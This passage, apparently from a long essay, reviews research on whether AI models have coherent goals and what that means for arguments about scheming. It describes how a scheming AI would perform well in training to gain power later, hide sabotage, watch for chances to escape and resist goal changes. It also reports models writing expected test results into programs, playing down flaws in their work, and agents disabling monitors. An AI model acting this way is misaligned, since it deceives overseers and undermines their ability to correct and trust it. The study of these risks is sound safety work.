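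In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser. A conventional program started from random points and moved step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The transformers, which had between about 47,000 and 5 million weights, learned to predict each step, and then had to produce the whole sequence of steps from their own predictions. Larger transformers ended closer to the lowest point. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so the remaining errors were mostly scattered rather than systematic. The researchers conclude that the transformers learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

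These transformers had only one objective to learn, and their training data contained thousands of correct demonstrations of it. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a proxy fits the training data equally well, as it did for the agents that failed very consistently by running to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

Hägele and colleagues recognise a related limit. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between the training objective and what the developer wanted. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it is not negligible, they expect it to account for most of the error in very capable models, because better training reduces the variance and the first gap but not the second. They therefore want more research on badly specified objectives and reward hacking.

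### Disputes over the measure

Critics objected that error-incoherence doesn't measure coherence in the ordinary sense. We normally call someone coherent if her actions fit together, but this metric compares separate attempts at the same task, not the steps within one attempt. A broken model that answers "B" to every question has an error-incoherence of zero. A model that is almost always right and occasionally makes a random slip has an error-incoherence close to 1, although it pursues its task very reliably.

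This is easy to calculate for the coding tasks, because the researchers ran automatic tests on each repair and counted each test as passed or failed. Suppose a model fails a test at random with probability $q$. Its error is $q$, its squared bias is $q^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$, so its error-incoherence is $1-q$. Error-incoherence can therefore rise solely because a model becomes more competent. If the model's failure rate falls from 90% to 10%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

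The authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They adopted the narrower term and revised their text to say that they measure the make-up of a model's errors, separately from their number. They still consider the make-up important. Even if a model rarely fails, they would prefer it to fail differently each time, because it is then less likely to be consistently pursuing some other goal.

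The critics also said that consistent errors can come from a lack of ability rather than from a goal. A small model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong has a high bias, but it has no goal of spreading a falsehood about chemistry. Most of the tasks test knowledge and skill, so the results give little evidence about what a model would do if it understood a task perfectly but had a different goal. The researchers replied that they trust measured trends to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. That may be right for the trends they measured, but those mostly concern mistakes of skill.

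Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. One critic suggested that a short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while longer arguments can make any of them look plausible. The variation in answers would then come from the question. A model might also reason for longer because it is going back and forth between answers. Long reasoning seems to be more a sign that a model's answers will vary than a cause of the variation, since making models reason for longer in the experiment with reasoning budgets usually reduced error-incoherence slightly.

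Some critics added that companies train models to complete ever longer tasks, which requires them to stay on course. The researchers answered that this training reduces the total number of errors without targeting either kind. They also pointed out that variance builds up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects it. The taxi network similarly got lost after repeated detours.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

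Work on models' stated preferences seems to support the opposite conclusion about model size. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison several times in both orders, because models may favour whichever option comes first.

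They then looked for a utility function that could explain the answers. Since a model doesn't always answer the same way, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and predicted the chance that the model would choose it over $y$ as

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is a standard function that turns 0 into a probability of 50% and 1 into about 84%. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

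These utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Cyclic preferences, like those of the trader who kept swapping fruit, occurred in less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random answers would have produced cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an ideal agent would. Mazeika and colleagues could partly read the utilities from the models' activations using probes, which were more accurate in larger models.

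Mazeika and colleagues' test of completeness is weaker. They take larger models' greater confidence as a sign of more complete preferences, but a test that forces a model to answer "A" or "B" can't reveal a preferential gap.

One of their findings, however, suggests a difference from an ideal agent. GPT-4o discounted delayed money along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, and such curves fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that this gives considerable weight to the distant future. It also makes preferences change as time passes. Suppose an agent divides every sum by one plus the number of years it has to wait. It would rather have $1,000 now than $1,500 in a year, which it values at $750. But it would rather have $1,500 in five years ($250) than $1,000 in four ($200). If it chooses the $1,500, then after four years it will want to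 switch to the $1,000.

### Raising the value one step at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model really prefers one outcome to another, it should still do so when the first outcome gets better. They therefore turned outcomes from the earlier study into "value ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best. A made-up example is a ladder that starts with a village getting a yearly visit from a nurse and ends with the village getting its own hospital.

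They used another AI model to check the order of the versions in each ladder, and kept 100 ladders. They then compared every version with each of 30 unrelated outcomes 20 times. A ladder passes the test against an outcome only if, at each of its six steps, the tested model chooses the higher version over that outcome at least as often as the lower one.

The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time on average. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Yet a model might choose the village with a weekly clinic over an unrelated outcome, then choose that outcome over the village with a hospital.

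The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. If each step went the right way 92% of the time, independently of the others, only about 61% of comparisons would pass all six steps. The models' choices generally followed the ladders, and a version's position helped predict choices the researchers had held back. The result is therefore compatible with a utility function that predicts most choices but gets many close ones wrong.

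It is harder to reconcile with the claim that consistency grows with size. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model passed most often.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this makes the small ones more consistent. If so, comparisons within a family don't isolate the effect of size. Switching on reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, which agrees with the effect of larger reasoning budgets on error-incoherence, but it lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

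Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements among the people who wrote their training text. A model trained on both sides of an argument may take one side in one comparison and the other in the next.

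### From stated preferences to behaviour

Stated preferences matter less if they don't influence what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities influence answers to other questions, but it doesn't show that they influence actions.

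*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the choice test on seven newer models before using the results in behavioural experiments. A single ranking for each subject predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, and concludes that preferences can fail to work as incentives. Both this study and the ladder study tested GPT-5.4 Mini. A utility ranking predicted 94.3% of its held-back choices, but it passed only 54.1% or 74.3% of the ladder comparisons, depending on whether it could reason. Either result alone would give a misleading impression of the model's consistency.

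Numerical judgements may be less consistent than simple choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to read a person's description of what she wanted and make estimates such as how much she would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. In a hypothetical case, a model might judge one flight to be worth $30 more than a second, the second $30 more than a third, and the first $100 more than the third. The ranking is consistent, but the first two amounts imply that the last should be $60. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so the result doesn't directly concern their own goals, but it matters to developers who plan to let AI agents act on such estimates.

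### Testing whether models use their abilities

A direct test of goal-directedness gives a model a goal and examines how the model pursues it. A model that fails may lack the abilities the task requires, or it may not be using them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by first measuring the model's relevant abilities. It then estimates how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task and compares that estimate with the model's actual performance.

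Suppose a model finds 90% of the mistakes on any single page when checking that page is its only task, but finds only 60% of the mistakes in a long report. Its ability to spot mistakes doesn't explain the difference. It may be checking some pages carelessly, or losing track of which ones it has checked. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The measure concerns goals that a user assigns, so a low score doesn't show that a model has some other goal of its own.

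In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers first checked that an agent had the necessary abilities, then altered its environment in ways that left the task equally difficult, as turning a maze on its side would. The agent still performed well. It also managed tasks in which it had to reach one goal in order to reach another. But it did worse as tasks got harder, and its behaviour was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals, which an ideal agent would ignore. The researchers also used probes to look for information about the goal in the agent's activations before and after it reasoned.

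### Whether goal-directedness can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such test can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise, for example, a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. The standard example is a mouse that keeps moving toward cheese.

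Rajcic and Søgaard ask what goal a mouse has when it runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and all of these predict the same path. Someone has to choose which descriptions to compare, and the result depends on that choice. Adding a second mouse makes the goal harder to identify. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing its rival or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, we have to model what each mouse expects of the other, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

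Some researchers doubt that looking inside a system can settle whether it pursues a given goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. A mouse may also pursue cheese while internally representing only something yellow. The researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a particular model of agents fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

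The experiment only weakly supports such a general conclusion. A different program might have succeeded, and telling two sets of weights apart is not the same problem as finding a goal in one working network. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi network's goal compass, the taxi drove a different way, and that result doesn't depend on how anyone describes the taxi.

The argument about descriptions is stronger, but the measurements still aren't arbitrary. The speed of a train depends on what we measure it against, yet people who measure it against the track will get the same answer. Likewise, once researchers specify a goal and a set of situations, how well the goal predicts behaviour is a matter of fact. When two descriptions of a goal have made the same predictions so far, researchers can test a case where the predictions differ. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a large meal,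 "an end to hunger" predicts its behaviour better than "any cheese". Some finer distinctions will always be untested, but many of them won't affect what anyone needs to predict.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Under those conditions, error-incoherence describes how a model's mistakes vary around a target the researchers chose. A fitted utility function summarises the choices a model makes from a particular list when it is required to choose. A goal-directedness score applies to the tasks tested. None of these measures supports a general claim that AI models are, or are not, becoming more coherent.

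Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe AI agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can see whether a pattern of behaviour persists as conditions change. This avoids defining the goal in advance, but the simulation has to resemble the situations the agents will later face. That is hard to ensure because the ways people use these agents keep changing.

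## What the difference means for arguments about misaligned AI

The maze agent that sought red objects happened to score well in training despite having the wrong goal, but a more capable system could do this deliberately. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses *scheming* to mean performing well in training to gain power later, for the system itself or for other AIs. He compares it to a campaigning politician who professes deep concern for each voter's pet issue.

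A schemer has to understand that it is in training and how training works. It has to want something beyond the *episode*, the stretch of time over which training scores its actions. It also has to conclude that a high score now will help it get that thing later, for example because developers would otherwise change its goals. Carlsmith considered a system trained with 2023 methods that is somewhat more capable than humans, has coherent goals, and understands its situation. He estimated a chance of about 25% that such a system would be performing well in training in substantial part for this reason.

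Much of his concern comes from a counting argument. If a high score leads to power, many different goals give a system a reason to seek a high score, whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, whereas few goals lead to a high score directly. The AI Optimists blog essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. Almost all the functions that fit 992 addition problems give wrong answers to the other hundred million or so, yet networks trained on those 992 generalise to new sums.

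Carlsmith agrees that selection can outweigh the number of schemer-like goals. Even if there were $2^{100}$ of them for every other goal, a hundred updates that each eliminated half the remaining candidates could make up the difference, and training involves millions of updates. He still thinks that "lots of goals" leading to scheming is cause for alarm, since nobody knows whether training selects for or against them.

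AI Optimists also objects to counting goals. Counting goals instead of behaviours makes sense, at best, if the goal comes first and produces the behaviour, as in a system with clean goal-directedness. If "goal" is only a name for a pattern in what the system does, goals don't exist separately from behaviour for training to select among. One can reply that a goal may be a mechanism inside the system, like the taxi network's goal compass, but then the argument needs evidence that such a mechanism exists. Three other steps in the case for scheming need the same evidence.

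### Changing the goal and keeping the rest

Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins during an episode, but the system has come to want anything round and gold, so it sometimes wastes time on medals. Training could improve its score by teaching it to tell coins from medals. Training could also improve its score by making it want round gold things at any time, not just during the episode. If it understood its situation, it would then collect coins for now to keep the developers from changing it. If the system's goal is stored separately from its skills, this second change only requires deleting "during this episode" from the goal, and all the skills immediately serve the new goal.

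Gradient descent might not be able to make this change even in a clean system, because each small step has to improve the score. A system that cares very slightly about the distant future may not care enough to start working for its score. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection, but he can't rule out a gradual path.

The change would also be much larger in a messy system, whose shortcuts and habits of attention all concern the current episode. Training would have to build habits of long-term planning as well as a new goal, which would take more than teaching the system to ignore medals.

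Carlsmith illustrates the opposing argument with restaurants. If there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of someone's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. The argument is that so many goals would motivate scheming that one of them is probably close to the system's current goal. But he notes that the argument is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in one neighbourhood. In a messy system, the goals that motivate scheming may well be clustered in this way, since they all require much the same long-term habits. Training on long tasks would instil some of those habits anyway, which is one reason he expects month-long episodes to make scheming more likely.

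A small internal change can redirect a trained system, as in Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network, but that network was trained with a new destination for every ride. A language model also gets a new task with every prompt, so it may well represent the current task separately. That wouldn't show that it has a lasting goal of its own, or that training could change such a goal as easily.

### Whether a schemer's goal would stop changing

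Scheming to protect its goals helps a system only if the scheming keeps training from changing them. According to what Carlsmith calls the *crystallization hypothesis*, a system's goals basically stop changing once it starts seeking a high score as a means to something else. On this view, the system already directs all its abilities at the score, so changing its goal could only direct them at something less useful. Training would therefore improve the system's abilities without changing its goal.

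To test this, he imagines that a trillionaire offers him billions of dollars, which he could give away, if he first stacks bricks in a desert for a million years. During that time, whenever he stacks better than expected, a machine adjusts his neurons to make whatever he just did more likely. If the hypothesis is right, he can protect his altruism by stacking as well as possible. He doubts that this would work. He thinks he might learn to love good brick-stacking and feel revulsion at badly placed bricks, because his skills and values would share the same habits of attention.

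In grokking, a network changes its method after it already fits its training examples. This is some evidence against a general rule that networks stop changing once they score well, though the change is in how the network calculates, not in a goal.

Even a goal in a separate slot could change. Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that if wanting paperclips and wanting staples both motivate the same good performance, training for a high score won't keep the goal at paperclips. The goal could drift, or another pressure in training, such as weight decay, could change it. A system that wants paperclips but expects to want staples later has less reason to try to score well.

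The argument for scheming can hold even if a system's goal drifts somewhat. A system that wants paperclips might willingly leave its power to a successor that wants blue paperclips, because the successor would still make paperclips and would spend only some of its resources on paint. Goals can also persist, as they did in Brown and Young's agents, which often kept seeking objects that the second stage of training no longer rewarded. But the agents weren't trying to protect those goals, so the result doesn't show that a system can keep its goal by scoring well in training. Carlsmith considers a more active defence, in which the system checks its own goal and deliberately performs badly if the goal has changed. He thinks this would be hard, partly because training might remove the check.

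### Doing good work for an ulterior motive

The argument also assumes that a schemer does its tasks about as well as a system that values them. Carlsmith's example of two applicants for a factory-farm job gives reason to doubt this, because one applicant, Bob, loves animals and is therefore worse at the work than the other, Fred.

If the farm can train Bob, his values may change too. Carlsmith imagines an animal rights activist who works there for decades, attached to a machine like the brick-stacker's. He expects the activist to become much less soft-hearted towards the animals around him, though the activist might still donate his wages at the end. The same mixture of skills and values that makes Bob a worse worker also lets training change what he cares about. If AI systems are more like the spies who serve governments they despise, a schemer could score as well as any other system, and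 training on that score would do little to change its goal.

Carlsmith calls the argument from performance fairly speculative. Human workers have needs that an AI lacks, such as sleep. The difference in performance might also be too small to matter. Training may keep a schemer that performs slightly worse than the best possible worker if it stops when a system is good enough.

He also suggests that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than the training tasks do. An assistant that answers short requests can earn much of its reward with stored rules and tastes. A scheming assistant has to be helpful because it calculates that helpfulness leads to power, and it has to be ready to abandon its helpful habits when an opportunity comes. AlphaStar would need to be far more goal-directed than StarCraft requires if it were winning games as part of a long-term plan for power.

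Carlsmith doesn't emphasize this point, because he assumes that the systems he compares with schemers can also reason flexibly about their goals. The gap should narrow as developers train models on longer and more varied tasks, which themselves require planning.

A system could also behave well in training and badly afterwards without planning to. The model that Barzdukas and colleagues built answered questions that carried one label and refused questions that carried another, which requires only a stored rule. However, a system following such a rule would respond the same way to a real opportunity to misbehave and to a trap made to look like one, unless the two differ in some way that the rule happens to detect.

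### The computation that scheming takes

A schemer has to do some reasoning that doesn't help with the task. It has to work out that it should aim for a high score, and keep checking whether it can safely escape or seize power. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also has to hide the sabotage. Selection for efficiency should favour systems that skip this extra reasoning.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much of a schemer's computation goes into deciding to seek a high score. If a network can take 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and the decision takes ten, the schemer uses 0.1% of its computation on it. The schemer might also have a simpler goal, which would take fewer parameters to represent. He estimates that saving at about 0.0001% of the network's parameters, because a capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty whether or not it values them. He therefore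 expects efficiency to count against scheming overall.

But he also thinks that other influences, such as when the developers stop training, could easily outweigh differences this small. A system could make the difference even smaller by reasoning in parallel with its task, or by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Storing it is risky for the schemer, because training could then keep the habit and remove the goal that led to it.

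It is harder for a schemer to check for opportunities once and store the result. Carlsmith compares the schemer to someone planning a crime in a heavily monitored state where the police keep staging fake chances to commit one. A schemer that waits too long gives people more time to make AI safe, but its work suffers if it thinks about escape too much. Sabotage lowers its score more directly, since doing badly on a task that people can check loses points by definition. These problems would be smaller for a system far more capable than its overseers, because it could deceive them easily.

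AI Optimists give two further reasons to think that training disfavours scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions for which small changes in input produce small changes in output, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. The point about depth is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning.

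Written reasoning also changes Carlsmith's estimate. If a model writes 5,000 tokens for a task and uses 50 of them to decide whether to scheme (both numbers are invented), that is 1% of its output, ten times his figure, and a developer who reads the text may notice. A model that reached the same decision within a few layers, without writing it down, would use a far smaller share of its computation. Developers could discourage the written deliberation by penalising length, but time penalties can also make a planner more likely to pursue a proxy.

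Recent misbehaviour by AI models partly fits the efficiency argument. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program or playing down problems with their work. The paper calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like *fitness-seeking*, which means wanting to do well in training and evaluation for its own sake. A fitness-seeker needs less reasoning than a system that has to work out why a high score would serve some distant goal.

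These observations don't measure how much extra computation scheming requires, and a successful schemer wouldn't appear in a list of misbehaviour that people have noticed. There is also evidence that the extra computation required is falling. Recent models already reason about whether they are being tested and what a grader would reward, and a schemer would need to do much of the same reasoning.

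### Whether messy systems are safer

Even if these arguments depend on clean goal-directedness, messy systems can still be dangerous. People are an example, as Carlsmith points out. Their values, habits and skills are thoroughly mixed, and some of them still seek power. They don't always seek it as a means to something else, because a person can simply enjoy it. A system is dangerous whenever it reliably brings about harmful outcomes, whatever the mechanism.

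A separable objective is not enough to make a system a schemer. AI Optimists describe a hospital planner in which a language model proposes plans and a trained classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the planner could choose among vastly more plans, they expect it would pick something like cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than blackmailing the hospital. The classifier learned from ordinary medical plans, so nothing in its training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score. This argument seems right for a classifier that judges descriptions of plans, but it is less reassuring for a system that accurately predicts each plan's effects. Patients who need surgery would be harmed in either case.

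Systems that follow stored rules may at least fail less purposefully. Two coding agents might both shut down a monitoring program, one because it has a rule to stop any program that uses a lot of memory, and the other because its goal is to work unobserved. If the developers lock the monitor, the first agent carries on with its work, but the second may still avoid being monitored because it looks for a computer that has no monitor.

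But stored rules can also produce skilful behaviour toward the wrong goal, as they did in the CoinRun agent. A messy system may also be able to plan, as people can, and use its planning for whichever desire is active. The scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured would make a long secret plan harder to carry out, but they were mostly errors of skill.

Copies of a schemer may all share one goal, so they could cooperate. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to be easier to defend against, because each pursues only its own reward and would report another copy if doing so earned it more reward. Developers could also satisfy many of them with few resources. Yet fitness-seekers could contribute to a catastrophe even without a long-term goal. They might produce safety research that looks convincing wherever people can check it and is poor everywhere else. Someone trying to take power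 could also win them over with rewards.

### Whether reflection would tidy a messy system

A messy system might become less messy once it could think about its own goals. If its desires conflict, it will sometimes undo its own work, like the trader who paid to swap fruit in a circle. It could avoid this by deciding how much each desire matters. People do something similar. Carlsmith suggests that many longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, start with an ordinary wish to be kind to those around them and turn it into a far more ambitious goal. A system that expects developers to change its goals also has a reason to decide which ones it most wants to keep.

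On the other hand, people have always been able to reflect, and few end up with a single goal. They often let their goals change, and sometimes they invite it. Some people have children because they expect to become parents who care about things they don't care about now. Someone who organised her life around serving God and then loses her faith has to find something else to do. An agent that maximised one fixed goal would try to prevent such changes.

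Those who think people have fixed goals reply that the drives for food, warmth and safety are much more stable, and that people go to great lengths to satisfy them. That is generally true, but hunger strikers and martyrs override even these drives for reasons they find compelling.

Evidence from humans is limited because people can't edit their brains. A person who decides that cookies are not worth eating may still grab one as she passes the jar. An AI system that could write instructions for its later copies, or help to train its successor, might act on its conclusions more thoroughly. If so, we can infer less about what such a system would become from the fact that people stay messy.

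The system's conclusions would also be hard to predict. It would have to judge its desires using the same mixture of desires and habits, so the result might depend on which of them were active when it started. Redwood Research raises the related possibility that a model that wants reward may find, after deployment, that nobody is giving it any. It might then reconsider what it wants and settle on something more ambitious. If the new goal could spread between copies, for instance through shared memory, this would have to happen in only one of them. As an example of a trait that spread, Redwood Research cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. Tests before deployment might therefore be a poor guide to a model's goals some months later.

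### Retargeting the search

A separable goal might make a dangerous system easier to correct. Wentworth, who expects training to produce a general-purpose search that accepts many goals, has proposed to "retarget the search". Researchers would find where in the network the search takes in its goal, find the network's own representation of what they want it to pursue, and connect the two. They would replace only the top-level goal, so the search could still generate subgoals, such as getting to the airport. They would still have to specify the right goal, but they would no longer depend on training to install it.

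One objection is that the search may contribute little. A hard problem has far too many possible plans to compare, so most of the work is proposing a few good ones. Suppose a system's heuristics suggest ten ways to sell more soft drinks. If researchers change its goal from sales to public health, it will choose the least unhealthy of those ten sales campaigns. Wentworth answers that a general search can make new heuristics for a new goal, as the route planner does with straight-line distances, and that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal.

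A critic also asked why training wouldn't already have made reward the top-level goal if a system would work well with one fixed goal at the top. Wentworth thinks that researchers who knew enough about an adult's brain, and could edit it, could retarget even a person. But the result would be quite unlike a normal human, because most people rely mostly on stored habits and seldom use their general ability to search.

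Judging by the networks researchers have examined, retargeting would often only partly work. Giving the chess network's look-ahead a new goal would leave the stored preferences that sometimes override the look-ahead. Researchers couldn't easily change the Sokoban network's ratings of routes without disturbing the routes themselves, and editing the maze network's cheese signals only partly redirected the network. The taxi network is the most encouraging case for retargeting.

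Training may not produce a fully separable goal unless developers give up some efficiency to get one. AI Optimists quote Millidge's argument that full separation is inefficient because the system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. Developers might accept some loss of performance in exchange for a goal they could read and change.

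Other people could also change a separable goal. Redwood Research suggests that developers might redirect a fitness-seeker just by telling it what they will reward, if they have been honest with it in the past. An outsider who offered a believable reward might redirect it in the same way. A separable goal would also make it easier for training to turn a system into a schemer through a small change, but researchers would have a better chance of catching it. A schemer behaves well in behavioural tests, so researchers would need to look inside it, and a goal stored in one place is easier to find than one spread across thousands of habits.
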